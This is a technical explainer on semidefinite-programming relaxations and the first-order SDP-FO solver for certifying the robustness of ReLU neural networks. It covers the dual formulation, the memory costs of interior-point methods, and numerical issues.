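# First-order semidefinite programming solvers for verifying large neural networks

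## What is being certified, and why interior-point solvers run out of memory

Neural network verification is the task of proving that a trained network behaves as required on every input in some set. Such a proof rules out failures that testing could miss. One family of methods turns the question into a semidefinite program (SDP), an optimisation problem whose unknown is a symmetric matrix with no negative eigenvalue. SDPs yield strong proofs, even for networks that weren't designed to be verified, but they are hard to solve. The standard tool, the interior-point method, takes precise Newton steps that require very large matrices, so in practice it works only for small networks. First-order methods use only gradients, so each step takes little memory and computation, though they need many steps and reach lower precision. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient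 semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presents SDP-FO, a first-order solver for verifying neural networks.

### The question put to the network

Most of this work concerns ReLU networks. An input, such as the 784 pixel values of a small greyscale image, passes through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the incoming vector by a weight matrix, adds a constant vector, and applies the rectified linear unit, ReLU(a) = max(a, 0), to every entry. A neuron's value is called its activation, and N is the number of activations in the whole network, including the inputs. The final layer outputs one score per class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

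Verifying a network means checking whether its output meets a stated condition for every input in a given set. Dathathri and colleagues write the condition as φ(x) ≤ 0, where x contains all the network's activations, and define opt as the largest value of φ(x) over the inputs in that set. The condition holds for every input in the set exactly when opt ≤ 0.

Researchers most often study robustness to bounded input changes. An attacker may shift each pixel by at most ε, and the question is whether any such shift changes the predicted class. Here φ is the score of one wrong class minus the score of the right class, so a ten-class digit classifier needs nine queries per image.

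A network's robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that it classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is an attack that repeatedly nudges the input in the direction that most raises a wrong class's score and clips the result back into the allowed range. PGD accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly even after the attack. It is an upper limit on robust accuracy because a better attack might succeed on more inputs. Verified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. It is a lower limit because a verifier can fail to prove robustness for an input that is robust. *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) reports a four-layer digit classifier with a PGD accuracy of 91% and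 a verified accuracy of 82% at ε = 0.1, so its robust accuracy lies between those figures.

That classifier is a verification-agnostic network, meaning its makers trained it without regard to the method that would later verify it. The definition allows training on PGD attacks, which they did, but excludes any extra training term that makes the later proof easier.

### Two relaxations and a dual

Computing opt exactly is NP-hard in general, and exact methods can take time exponential in the number of neurons, as Zhang (2020) points out in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*. But a verifier only needs an upper bound on opt that is below zero. A relaxation gives an upper bound by enlarging the set of activations until the problem becomes tractable. The bound is valid because the maximum over a larger set can't be lower. If the set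 is much too large, though, the bound may be too loose to fall below zero.

The linear-programming (LP) relaxation replaces the graph of each ReLU with a triangle, drawn between the lowest and highest values that the neuron's input can take. If that range lies on one side of zero, the triangle collapses to a line and the relaxation is exact, but otherwise the triangle includes activations that the real neuron could never produce. Worse, the LP relaxes each neuron separately. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between −ε and ε and two neurons, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂). They plot the result without giving numbers, but a short calculation shows that the true maximum of z₁ + z₂ is 2ε, while the LP permits 3ε because it lets both neurons lie on the upper edges of their triangles at once.

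Training a network against the LP bound can hide this weakness. On one network trained this way, only about 20% of hidden neurons switched sides on a typical input, and the LP failed to certify 22% of 1,000 test digits. On a network trained against a different bound, 75% of the neurons switched sides and the LP failed on 97% of the digits. On the verification-agnostic four-layer network, it failed on every digit.

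An SDP relaxation adds variables for the products of pairs of activations. If the vector v contains a 1 and all the activations, these products are entries of the matrix P = vvᵀ. A ReLU's behaviour then becomes a few linear conditions on the entries of P, given in the next section. P must also have rank one, but the relaxation drops this requirement and keeps only the weaker one that P have no negative eigenvalue. The weaker condition still ties all the entries together, so z₁ and z₂ can no longer vary independently. In the two-neuron example, the SDP bound is (1 + √2)ε, about 2.41ε, which closes more than half of the gap between the LP bound and the true value. For a single hidden layer of random ±1 weights, with as many neurons as inputs, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the LP bound exceeds the SDP bound by a factor that grows as the square root of the input dimension. On the three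 trained networks, the SDP left 20%, 20% and 18% of digits uncertified.

The SDP is still a relaxation, though. Zhang studied a variant of the attack problem in which the attacker steers the network towards a target output, and proved that the SDP is exact for one hidden layer under mild assumptions and usually loose for several. In his tests on a convolutional network, it was exact in every instance with one layer and in none with two or more. The SDP therefore loses some tightness on deep networks, whichever solver one uses.

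The primal problem searches over activations, or over P, for the largest φ. To form the dual, we write each constraint as hⱼ ≥ 0, choose a non-negative weight λⱼ for it, and add λⱼhⱼ to the objective. The added terms cannot lower the objective at any point that satisfies the constraints, so the maximum of the new objective over all points, without the constraints, is at least as high as the original maximum. This is called weak duality. For example, the maximum of x subject to x² ≤ 1 is 1. With weight 1, the new objective is x + (1 − x²), which peaks at 1.25. With weight ½, it peaks at 1. Both are valid upper bounds, and the dual problem is to find the weights that give the lowest bound.

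This helps verification because any feasible choice of weights (the dual variables) yields a valid bound, so a solver working on the dual can stop when the bound drops below zero or when it reaches a time limit. The bound then exceeds opt by the relaxation gap, which comes from dropping the rank condition, plus the optimisation gap, which comes from stopping before reaching the best weights.

### Counting the cost of a Newton step

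An interior-point method keeps its matrix strictly inside the feasible region and moves towards the optimum by Newton steps, each of which solves a system of linear equations. With an n-by-n matrix and m constraints, the system is m by m, with one unknown per constraint, and it is usually dense. Storing it takes m² numbers, and factorising it takes on the order of m³ operations. The method also stores a few n-by-n matrices. It needs relatively few steps. *Complexity of Chordal Conversion for Sparse Semidefinite Programs with Small Treewidth* (2023) gives a bound on their number that grows as √n times the logarithm of the precision required.

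Researchers have long complained about the memory use of interior-point solvers. Borchers and Young attributed the solvers' trouble with larger problems to storage, and Tu and Wang (2014), in *Practical first order methods for large scale semidefinite programming*, judged interior-point methods practical only at small scale. Dathathri and colleagues cite Tu and Wang for the scaling figures now common in the verification literature, which are n⁴ for memory and n⁶ for time, where n is the number of neurons.

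Compared with m² and m³, those figures imply that m is of order n². This is the worst case for any SDP, because an n × n symmetric matrix has only n(n + 1)/2 distinct entries to constrain. *Modified Interior-Point Method for Large-and-Sparse Low-Rank Semidefinite Programs* (2017) states the same two figures as worst-case complexities for matrix completion. On that problem, a standard solver on a 16 GB machine ran out of memory when n exceeded about 800, and just storing one of the Newton matrices would have taken 1,600 GB.

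Some papers also give per-step times that are cubic in n. *A Faster Interior Point Method for Semidefinite Programming* (2020) finds that the largest term in the time per step is usually mn², the time needed to read the whole input. This is cubic in n if m is proportional to n, and quartic if m is proportional to n². Chiu and Zhang (2024), in *Well-conditioned Primal-Dual Interior-point Method for Accurate Low-rank Semidefinite Programming*, get n³ time and n² memory per step for problems with low-rank solutions. They reformulate the Newton system so that it does not become ill-conditioned near the optimum, then solve it iteratively instead of factorising it.

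In the formulation of Raghunathan and colleagues, each hidden neuron in a ReLU network adds three constraints for the ReLU and at most one for its range, and each input adds one constraint for its range. With N activations, the matrix has side n = N + 1, so the number of constraints m is at most about 4n. For their four-layer network, with 784 inputs and 350 hidden neurons, n is 1,135 and m is 2,135. This count is derived from the constraint list, and neither group reports it. The table gives the calculated memory for one Newton matrix at 8 bytes per entry.

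| Network | n | Memory if m = 4n | Memory if m = n²/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-layer digit classifier | 1,135 | 0.16 GB | 3.3 TB |
| Nine layers of 200 neurons, 784 inputs | about 2,500 | 0.8 GB | 78 TB |
| Network with 10,000 activations | about 10,000 | 13 GB | 20 PB |

The bottom row can be compared with a much-quoted estimate by Dathathri and colleagues, who put the interior-point memory for a network with 10,000 activations at about 10 petabytes. They reason that memory is quadratic in the size of the matrix in their dual problem, which has 10⁸ entries, and 10⁸ squared is 10¹⁶. Taking m = n²/2 constraints and storing only half of the symmetric Newton matrix also gives 10 petabytes, so the estimate is right for a general SDP with as many constraints as it can hold. But the ReLU relaxation, posed economically, has only m = 4n constraints, and for it the estimate is too high by a factor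 of several hundred thousand.

The larger m may come from the modelling software. Raghunathan and colleagues used YALMIP, a MATLAB toolbox that translates a problem into the form a solver expects, with the commercial interior-point solver MOSEK. By default, YALMIP treats every distinct entry of the unknown matrix as a separate variable and passes the problem to the solver in dual form. Each of these variables then counts as one of the m constraints, so m is about n²/2. YALMIP's documentation calls this "very inefficient" for problems that are naturally in primal form. Its *Automatic dualization* page, which offers a command to avoid the problem, adds that effort depends mainly on the number of dual-form variables and the size of the matrices. Löfberg (2012), YALMIP's author, likewise told a user in *On the dual form* that a matrix P uses O(n²) variables by default.

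Raghunathan and colleagues don't say which form they used, but it was almost certainly the one with the smaller m, because their SDPs took only about 25 minutes per example on a 4-core CPU. With m = n²/2, the 784 inputs alone would have required a Newton matrix of some 760 GB. Zhang reports that MOSEK took 5 to 20 minutes on a network with 49 inputs and three layers of 50 neurons, where n is only 200. That is slow given that the problem Raghunathan and colleagues solved was more than five times larger, and it would fit the larger m, though slower convergence could also explain it.

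Interior-point methods still require a lot of computation besides the factorisation. A general-purpose solver that treats each constraint as a full matrix can need on the order of n⁴ operations just to assemble the Newton system, even when m is proportional to n. But for networks of about 10,000 activations, interior-point methods do not necessarily need petabytes of memory. Running time is the more serious obstacle, and there is recent evidence about it.

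### Interior-point running times in 2026

In *Fast SDP certification of neural networks*, Boyer, Rambour and colleagues (2026) ran MOSEK on a machine with 64 cores and 264 GB of memory. One of their baselines was the SDP of Raghunathan and colleagues, with its single large matrix left whole. On a digit classifier with nine layers of 100 neurons (9x100), this baseline took a mean of 6,717 seconds per image, nearly two hours. On a 9x200 network it took 48,817 seconds, about thirteen and a half hours. Both means are over 30 images. The time for each image covers all the wrong classes, so a single SDP on the larger network took around an hour and a half. Boyer and colleagues report no certification rate for this baseline because they could not finish the full set of images in a reasonable time.

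These runs finished within 264 GB, which again rules out the n⁴ regime. Going from 100 to 200 neurons per layer raises n by only about half, because the 784 inputs stay the same, but the running time rose by a factor of 7.3. A cubic law predicts a factor of roughly 3.5, and a sixth-power law roughly 12. Two points are too few to determine the exponent, especially as the networks also differ in ε and in how many neurons the solver can discard beforehand. Even if growth is only cubic from here on, a network with 10,000 activations would need about four days per wrong class and more than a month per image, which is too slow to certify a test set.

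One way around this, while still using an interior-point solver, is to split P into smaller matrices, each covering two consecutive layers, and require them to agree where they overlap. This works because each layer interacts directly only with its neighbours. In tests by Boyer and colleagues, the layer-by-layer version took 559 seconds per image on 9x100 and 906 on 9x200. It certified 41 of 96 correctly classified images on the first network and 56 of 100 on the second. However, it scales poorly with the number of classes. On a network for CIFAR-100, an image dataset with 100 classes, one image took 72,136 seconds, while the undecomposed SDP failed to run.

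Boyer and colleagues' own contribution is to combine all the wrong classes in a single SDP and remove neurons that are always active over the allowed inputs. This reduced the time for the CIFAR-100 network to 2,091 seconds per image, with 121 of 139 images certified. On 9x100, though, it took ten times as long as the layer-by-layer version and certified fewer images (25 of 96). To speed it up further, they propose trying a conic bundle method, which is a first-order technique. So by mid-2026, interior-point solvers could handle fully connected networks with a couple of thousand neurons, taking minutes to hours per image.

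### When the interior disappears

Ueda, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) found in *Interior-Point Vanishing Problem in Semidefinite Relaxations for Neural Network Verification* that depth causes difficulties separate from those caused by size, even in tiny networks.

A strictly feasible point is a matrix that satisfies every constraint and has only positive eigenvalues. Interior-point methods depend on such points because they stay away from the boundary with a penalty that becomes infinite as an eigenvalue approaches zero. If every feasible matrix has a zero eigenvalue, there is no interior to move through. The stopping test also relies on strict feasibility. A solver usually stops when the primal and dual objectives meet, but the standard guarantee that both problems reach a common optimum requires both to be strictly feasible (Slater's condition). Without it, an optimum may exist only as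 a limit. MOSEK's *Duality in conic optimization* gives the ill-posed example of minimising x subject to 2xy ≥ 1 with x and y non-negative, where the value approaches 0 as y grows but no point attains it.

To measure how much interior a verification problem has, Ueda and colleagues computed the largest value the smallest eigenvalue of P can take over all feasible matrices. If this value is zero, the interior is empty. They trained networks with 20 neurons per layer and between 2 and 16 layers on images shrunk to 5 by 5 pixels, and used a solver with 512-bit arithmetic to limit rounding errors. On handwritten digits, the average value fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁵ at 2 layers to 4 × 10⁻⁹ at 8 layers, and was indistinguishable from zero from 10 layers on. The solver finished 98% of the instances at 8 layers, 18% at 10 and none at 16.

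Part of the explanation is that some neurons never fire for any allowed input. If even one neuron has an upper bound of zero, its range constraint forces its squared activation, a diagonal entry of P, to be zero, and P then cannot have all its eigenvalues positive. Verifiers routinely delete the neurons that a quick bounding method shows to be inactive, but finding all of them is about as hard as the original problem. The proof covers only neurons whose supplied bound is exactly zero, and those are the ones that get deleted. A missed neuron has a small positive upper bound u, which caps its diagonal entry at u² when its lower bound is zero, and that may be just as bad for a double-precision solver. Ueda and colleagues also prove that a neuron with very small incoming weights forces the smallest eigenvalue close to zero in the same way.

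Ueda and colleagues' most effective remedy was to delete the range constraints on all layers after the input. In a second experiment, with full-size digit images and an ordinary double-precision solver, the original SDP succeeded on 98% of instances at 8 layers, 14% at 10 and none at 12. Without the range constraints, it succeeded on all instances up to 12 layers and 66% at 16. They found that the relaxation stayed nearly as tight, and concluded that researchers had inherited these constraints from LP methods without good reason.

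That conclusion is too strong, because Raghunathan and colleagues had tried an SDP without the same constraints and got vacuous certificates, with more than 90% of inputs uncertified. Ueda and colleagues compared average bounds on narrow networks, and only on instances that every method could solve, which excludes most of the deep ones, whereas Raghunathan and colleagues counted certificates on wider networks. Anyone considering dropping the constraints should first check the effect on their own network.

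A thin interior does not always stop a solver. Ueda and colleagues found smallest eigenvalues at or near zero in four benchmark networks of 2 to 9 layers, including a 9x100 classifier, but Boyer and colleagues obtained certificates from MOSEK on a network of the same shape. MOSEK tolerates slight constraint violations, which helps it finish but also means that its answers should be checked.

Ueda and colleagues tested only interior-point methods, but they expect first-order solvers to suffer more because these lack the curvature information that Newton steps use. The theory is somewhat more encouraging. Every activation has finite bounds, so the dual always has strictly feasible points, and by standard duality results the primal and dual values then agree. However, there may be no finite dual weights that attain the best value. A first-order solver's bound would then keep creeping downwards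 without ever settling, and the solver might stop well short of a certificate that the relaxation could have given. By weak duality, the bound it had reached would still be valid.

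## Writing the network and the property as quadratic constraints

SDP-FO requires the objective and every constraint to be at most quadratic in the activations, which makes the problem a quadratically constrained quadratic program (QCQP). No polynomial equals the ReLU function, because ReLU has a kink at zero, but three polynomial constraints together define it exactly.

### The ReLU and the box

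Take one neuron with input x and activation y = max(x, 0). Raghunathan and colleagues replace the maximum with three conditions:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ x,  y(y − x) = 0.

The third condition forces y to equal either 0 or x, and the first two rule out the smaller value. The only y left for each x is the ReLU's output, so the encoding is exact. Inside a network, x is a weighted sum of the previous layer's activations, so the third condition multiplies activations from neighbouring layers, but never more than two at a time.

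Each activation also needs a lower bound l and an upper bound u, computed in advance. The range l ≤ x ≤ u is the same as (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to

x² − (l + u)x + lu ≤ 0.

For the hidden neurons of a real network, this box constraint is redundant because the input range and the ReLU conditions already imply it. It matters once the relaxation replaces x² with a separate matrix entry, P[x²]. Because P has no negative eigenvalue and has a 1 in its top-left corner, its entries are the averages of the activations, and of their pairwise products, under some probability distribution. The relaxation therefore replaces a single vector of activations with a distribution, and the constraints need to hold only on average. If m is the average of x, the box constraint limits the variance, P[x²] − m², to (u − m)(m − l), which is at most (u − l)²/4.

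Variance in x makes the relaxation loose. For a single neuron, the averaged third condition is P[y²] = P[xy], which implies that the average of y is at most ½(m + √P[x²]), where m is the average of x. With no variance, this limit equals max(m, 0), the correct ReLU output. With m = 0, the average of y can reach ½ if x ranges from −1 to 1, and 5 if x ranges from −10 to 10, although a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0. Raghunathan and colleagues reach the same conclusion geometrically by treating the entries of P as dot products between vectors.

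The SDP has a finite optimum even without box constraints on the hidden layers, because the input's box constraint bounds the activations in every later layer. But the guaranteed bound grows quickly with depth. Ueda and colleagues prove that if the squared activations of one layer sum to at most T, the squared activations of the next layer sum to at most (1 + T) times the sum of that next layer's squared weights and biases. For a 200-by-200 weight matrix with entries of typical size 0.1, the multiplier is about 400. This may be why Raghunathan and colleagues got vacuous certificates when they omitted the box constraints on the hidden layers.

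The relaxation remains somewhat loose even with the box constraints. In *A Semidefinite Relaxation Based Branch-and-Bound Method for Tight Neural Network Verification*, Lan, Brückner and Lomuscio (2023) trace this to the ReLU's quadratic condition. If P satisfies a box constraint, the averages satisfy it too, because m² can't exceed P[x²]. But the averages can violate the ReLU condition y(y − x) = 0 even when P satisfies it, because the matrix of its quadratic part can have one negative eigenvalue and P can have variance along the corresponding eigenvector. They tighten the relaxation by adding a constraint along each such direction.

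### The robustness objective

Write x₀ for the input and x₁ to x_L for the activations of the L hidden layers. The class scores are W_L x_L + b_L, with no ReLU. For true class t and wrong class j, the wrong-class score minus the true-class score is

φ(x) = (w_j − w_t)ᵀx_L + b_j − b_t,

where w_j is the row of W_L for class j. This is linear, so it fits the quadratic form easily. Only φ changes from one wrong class's query to the next, while the network constraints stay the same. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) points out, for methods based on bound propagation, that the intermediate bounds need computing only once per image, and the same holds here. Some papers, including those of Ueda and colleagues and Lan and colleagues, minimise the true-class score minus the wrong-class score and look for a positive bound. That is the same query with the sign reversed.

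### Building the Lagrangian

The dual's weighted objective is called the Lagrangian. Suppose layer i computes x_{i+1} = ReLU(W_i x_i + b_i). Dathathri and colleagues attach four groups of non-negative multipliers to this layer, one for each kind of constraint. In the table, a_i stands for W_i x_i + b_i, and ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication of two vectors.

| Multipliers | Constraint | Term added to φ |
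|---|---|---|
| λᵃ | x_{i+1} ≥ 0 | (λᵃ)ᵀx_{i+1} |
| λᵇ | x_{i+1} ≥ a_i | (λᵇ)ᵀ(x_{i+1} − a_i) |
| λᶜ | x_{i+1} ⊙ (x_{i+1} − a_i) ≤ 0 | −(λᶜ)ᵀ(x_{i+1} ⊙ (x_{i+1} − a_i)) |
| λᵈ | x_i ⊙ x_i − (l_i + u_i) ⊙ x_i + l_i ⊙ u_i ≤ 0 | −(λᵈ)ᵀ(x_i ⊙ x_i − (l_i + u_i) ⊙ x_i + l_i ⊙ u_i) |

Weak duality requires every added term to be non-negative wherever the constraints hold, so a constraint of the form "at most 0" has to be subtracted. Dathathri and colleagues write all four constraints in this form but add them to the Lagrangian, in both the preprint and the conference version. With those signs, maximising y with a weight of 1 on the constraint y ≥ 0 would give an upper bound of y − y = 0, even when y can be positive. The slip doesn't affect the rest of their derivation, which uses only the general form below.

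The third row replaces the ReLU's equality with an inequality. For real activations this changes nothing, because the first two constraints already make the product non-negative. After relaxation it could be slightly looser, since an equality would let λᶜ take either sign. The released code can handle both versions. According to its documentation, jax_verify's *SDP Verification*, the user supplies the Lagrangian as a function, the activation bounds, and the shape of each group of multipliers, and specifies which multipliers must be non-negative.

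Adding up all the layers gives a quadratic function of the full vector of activations:

𝓛(x, λ) = c(λ) + g(λ)ᵀx + ½ xᵀH(λ)x.

With the correct signs, layer i contributes the following:

- to the constant c, −b_iᵀλᵇ − (l_i ⊙ u_i)ᵀλᵈ;
- to the vector g, λᵃ + λᵇ + b_i ⊙ λᶜ in the entries for x_{i+1}, and (l_i + u_i) ⊙ λᵈ − W_iᵀλᵇ in those for x_i;
- to the matrix H, −2 diag(λᶜ) in the diagonal block for x_{i+1}, −2 diag(λᵈ) in the one for x_i, and diag(λᶜ)W_i, with its transpose, in the blocks that link the two layers.

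The robustness objective adds w_j − w_t to the entries of g for x_L, and b_j − b_t to c. In practice, automatic differentiation can extract these expressions from the Lagrangian, so nobody has to write them out.

For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of 𝓛 over the box l ≤ x ≤ u is an upper bound on opt. Every multiplier appears only to the first power, so c, g and H are affine in λ, and so is 𝓛 for a fixed x. The maximum of 𝓛 over x is therefore convex in λ, and finding the multipliers that give the tightest bound is a convex problem even though the network is not convex. If every multiplier is zero, 𝓛 equals φ, and the bound comes from the last hidden layer's box alone.

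### Intermediate bounds

Interval arithmetic gets l and u with the least computation. Split W_i into its positive entries W⁺ and its negative entries W⁻. The lowest possible input to the next layer's neurons is W⁺l_i + W⁻u_i + b_i, and the highest is W⁺u_i + W⁻l_i + b_i. Applying the ReLU to both gives l_{i+1} and u_{i+1}. These bounds can be loose because the method treats the activations in a layer as independent, and the errors compound from layer to layer. In the earlier two-neuron example, z₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and z₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) each range from 0 to 2ε, so a later neuron that adds them gets an upper bound of 4ε, twice the true maximum.

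CROWN, a bound-propagation method from 2018, tracks how each neuron depends on the input. It encloses each ReLU between two straight lines, then substitutes these back through the layers until every neuron has bounds that are linear in the input. In the example, the upper lines are z₁ ≤ ½(x₁ + x₂) + ε and z₂ ≤ ½(x₁ − x₂) + ε. Adding them cancels x₂ and lowers the bound to 3ε. CROWN takes more computation than interval arithmetic because it repeats the substitution for every layer, but the same bounds can be used for every wrong class. On one digit classifier, CROWN raised SDP-FO's verified accuracy from 83.0% to 91.2%.

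Later variants give even tighter bounds. Ueda and colleagues used α-CROWN, which also optimises the slopes of the lines. In *SDP-CROWN*, Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) use SDP principles to derive a linear bound that captures some of the coupling between neurons. They prove that this bound can be up to √n times tighter than bounds that treat each neuron separately. Any method can supply l and u if its bounds are valid.

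If the bounds are valid but loose, the certificate is still sound but weaker. Doubling the width of a range quadruples the largest variance that the box constraint allows. Loose bounds also make it harder to identify neurons whose input never changes sign. *Safety Verification and Robustness Analysis of Neural Networks via Quadratic Constraints* (Fazlyab, Morari and Pappas, 2019) shows how to exploit such neurons. If a neuron's input is never negative, y ≥ x holds with equality, so its multiplier may take either sign, and this extra freedom can lower the certified bound. The same applies to y ≥ 0 when the input is never positive.

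Wrong bounds are far more serious. Dathathri and colleagues assume that l and u are correct, and their guarantee depends on it. If an allowed input can drive a neuron to 1.2 but the supplied upper bound is 1, the box constraint excludes that input. The constraint's term in the Lagrangian can then be negative there, and the computed upper bound may fall below opt. The solver would converge as normal, and its result would likely look better the narrower the wrong range, but it could certify an image that has an adversarial example.

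One easy mistake is to use the range of a neuron's input as the range of its activation. If the input lies between −3 and −1, the activation is 0, which is outside that range. The interval formulas in Raghunathan and colleagues' paper omit the final ReLU, so anyone implementing them has to add it. Running many allowed inputs through the network and checking that every activation falls within its bounds will catch gross errors of this kind, but it can't prove the bounds correct.

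### Rescaling to [−1, 1]

The bounds have a second use. Dathathri and colleagues recentre and rescale every activation so that it lies between −1 and 1. With midpoint m = ½(l + u) and half-width r = ½(u − l), they substitute x = m + r ⊙ x̄ and optimise over x̄. The box constraint on each activation becomes x̄² ≤ 1, which makes the dual in the next section much simpler. With R = diag(r), the new coefficients are

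c̄ = c + gᵀm + ½ mᵀHm,  ḡ = R(g + Hm),  H̄ = RHR.

They are still affine in λ. The substitution is exact, so it doesn't change the bound. The intermediate bounds matter here too, because a neuron with a wide range gets a large r and therefore large entries in ḡ and H̄.

### Which networks and properties fit

The encoding allows any affine operation between activations. Dathathri and colleagues list fully connected layers, convolutions and average pooling. A skip connection, which adds an earlier layer's activations to a later layer's input, is also allowed because the sum is still affine, but it adds blocks to H that link non-adjacent layers. The maximum y of two activations x₁ and x₂ has an encoding like the ReLU's, with y ≥ x₁, y ≥ x₂ and (y − x₁)(y − x₂) = 0. Nesting these pairwise maxima encodes max pooling.

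The property φ may be any quadratic function of the activations. Examples include conservation of energy in a learned model of a physical system and a limit on an autoencoder's squared reconstruction error, which Dathathri and colleagues also verified. Linear and mixed-integer solvers would first have to relax such an objective to a linear one. The input set can also take other shapes. If an attacker may move the original image x̂ by a Euclidean distance of at most ε, this adds one quadratic constraint, ‖x₀ − x̂‖² ≤ ε², and one multiplier. Fazlyab and colleagues give encodings for polytopes and ellipsoids.

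Extra constraints can tighten the relaxation, but they take more memory. The upper edge of the LP triangle is linear and adds only one multiplier per neuron. Fazlyab and colleagues also use the fact that when two neurons have the same activation function, the difference between their outputs lies between zero and the difference between their inputs. This gives a quadratic constraint for every pair of neurons, in any layers, and they report tighter bounds than those of Raghunathan and colleagues, especially for deep networks. But 10,000 neurons make about 50 million pairs, so if SDP-FO used all of them, it would lose its main advantage, which is that its memory use grows only linearly with the number of activations.

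Only piecewise-linear activation functions, such as the ReLU and leaky ReLU, have an exact encoding of this kind. For a smooth function such as tanh or the sigmoid, quadratic constraints can only enclose the curve, so the problem is looser than the original even before it is relaxed. The simplest enclosure for tanh is a sector, the region between two lines through the origin, written (y − αx)(y − βx) ≤ 0. If x lies between −2 and 2, Fazlyab and colleagues' formulas give β = 1 and α = tanh(2)/2, about 0.48. If x can range from −10 to 10, α drops to 0.1 and the sector is much wider. Intermediate bounds therefore affect smooth networks through both the box constraints and the encoding of the activation function.

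Khalife, Farhood and Garoche (2026), in *Quadratic Characterizations for Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, fit the constraints to the range that a neuron can take. They sample points on and off the activation function's curve and solve a small convex problem for a quadratic that is positive on the curve and negative at the chosen points outside it. Because this leaves the points between samples unchecked, they then check each candidate over the whole range and use only those that pass in the SDP. For tanh, they replace the curve with a polynomial plus a proven error margin and look for a sum-of-squares certificate, an algebraic proof that the quadratic is nowhere negative within that margin.

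## Turning the dual into an eigenvalue problem

For fixed multipliers λ, the dual bound is the maximum of 𝓛(x, λ) = c + gᵀx + ½xᵀHx over the box in which every rescaled activation lies between −1 and 1. (From here on, x, c, g and H are the rescaled versions, written without their bars.) This maximum is hard to compute when H has positive eigenvalues, because 𝓛 then curves upwards in some directions and can have separate local maxima at many of the box's 2ᴺ corners. *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang, 2018) describes the same difficulty in networks with one hidden layer and compares it to MAXCUT, the NP-hard problem of dividing a graph's nodes into two groups with as many edges as possible between them.

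SDP-FO therefore uses an upper bound on this maximum, which Dathathri and colleagues state as Proposition 1. The only computationally demanding part of the bound is the smallest eigenvalue of a matrix with N + 1 rows.

### From the box to a matrix condition

Put a 1 in front of the activations to get the vector v = (1, x₁, …, x_N), and arrange the coefficients of 𝓛 in a symmetric matrix:

M = [[0, gᵀ], [g, H]].

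Multiplying out gives vᵀMv = 2gᵀx + xᵀHx, so 𝓛 = c + ½vᵀMv. Next, choose a weight κᵢ ≥ 0 for each entry of v, including κ₀ for the leading 1, and let diag(κ) be the matrix with these weights on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Adding and subtracting ½Σκᵢvᵢ² gives

𝓛(x, λ) = c + ½ Σ κᵢvᵢ² − ½ vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v.

No vᵢ² exceeds 1, so the middle term is at most ½Σκᵢ. If diag(κ) − M has no negative eigenvalue, then vᵀ(diag(κ) − M)v is never negative, and subtracting it can't raise the total. So 𝓛(x, λ) ≤ c + ½Σκᵢ for every x in the box. By weak duality this is also an upper bound on opt, and the task becomes:

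minimise c(λ) + ½ Σ κᵢ over λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, subject to diag(κ) − M(λ) having no negative eigenvalue.

The first inequality requires κ ≥ 0, because a negative κᵢ would make κᵢvᵢ² exceed κᵢ whenever xᵢ was strictly inside its range. The inequality would also fail if an activation could leave its supplied range, so the proof needs correct intermediate bounds.

Dathathri and colleagues reach the same problem through Lagrangian duality. They replace vvᵀ with a general matrix X that has no negative eigenvalue and no diagonal entry above 1, and attach the weight ½κᵢ to each diagonal constraint. If ⟨A, B⟩ stands for the sum of the products of matching entries, the quantity to maximise over X is

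c + ½ Σ κᵢ − ½ ⟨diag(κ) − M, X⟩.

If diag(κ) − M has a negative eigenvalue with eigenvector w, setting X = t·wwᵀ and increasing t makes the expression grow without limit, so this κ gives no bound. If it has no negative eigenvalue, the inner product can't be negative, so X = 0 maximizes the expression and leaves c + ½Σκᵢ. This derivation is longer than the direct argument, but it also establishes how tight the bound is.

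The constraints xᵢ² ≤ 1 are redundant because 𝓛 already contains the box constraints with multipliers λᵈ. In rescaled coordinates, the λᵈ term for an activation with half-width r is r²λᵈ(1 − x²), and κᵢ contributes ½κᵢ(1 − xᵢ²). One can therefore set κᵢ to zero and raise the matching λᵈ by κᵢ/(2r²) without changing the matrix or the bound. Hence only κ₀ needs to be non-zero at an optimum, as Dathathri and colleagues show. The bound is then the maximum of 𝓛 over all of space rather than over the box. This substitution requires a λᵈ for every activation. The constraint list in the previous section has none for the last hidden layer, so κ supplies the box constraint there.

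### Repairing instead of projecting

A first-order method moves the multipliers along a subgradient, a generalised gradient that also exists at kinks, and the step can easily violate the constraints. The standard remedy is to project, meaning to move to the nearest feasible point. For λ ≥ 0 and κ ≥ 0, this only requires replacing negative entries with zero. The matrix condition is far harder. Even projecting a freely chosen n-by-n matrix onto the set of matrices with no negative eigenvalue takes a full eigendecomposition, which requires on the order of n³ operations. Ding and Grimmer (2020), in *Revisiting Spectral Bundle Methods*, identify this computation as a drawback of many competing methods, which perform it at every iteration. Here the matrix must also have the form diag(κ) − M(λ), so finding the nearest feasible multipliers would be another SDP.

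Dathathri and colleagues repair the point instead. Let s be the smallest eigenvalue of diag(κ) − M(λ). If s is negative, they add |s| to every κᵢ and leave λ alone. This adds |s| times the identity matrix, which raises every eigenvalue by exactly |s|. The smallest eigenvalue becomes zero, and the κᵢ stay non-negative because they only grew. The dual objective at the repaired point is

f(λ, κ) = c(λ) + ½ Σ κᵢ + ½ (N + 1) max(−s, 0).

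SDP-FO minimises f, which is defined for all non-negative λ and κ. The matrix condition is therefore no longer needed, and the only projection is setting negative entries to zero. Every iterate gives a valid bound as long as s is not overestimated, because f is always the dual objective at some feasible point. A later section deals with numerical error in the eigenvalue.

Proposition 1 corrects only for a negative s, but the algorithm listed by Dathathri and colleagues replaces each κᵢ with max(κᵢ − s, 0) whatever the sign of s. This is also valid, and slightly better. If s is positive, every κᵢ can drop by s, or to zero if it is smaller than s, without producing a negative eigenvalue, and this lowers the bound. The listing omits the factor ½ in front of the sum, which leaves the bound valid but looser than necessary.

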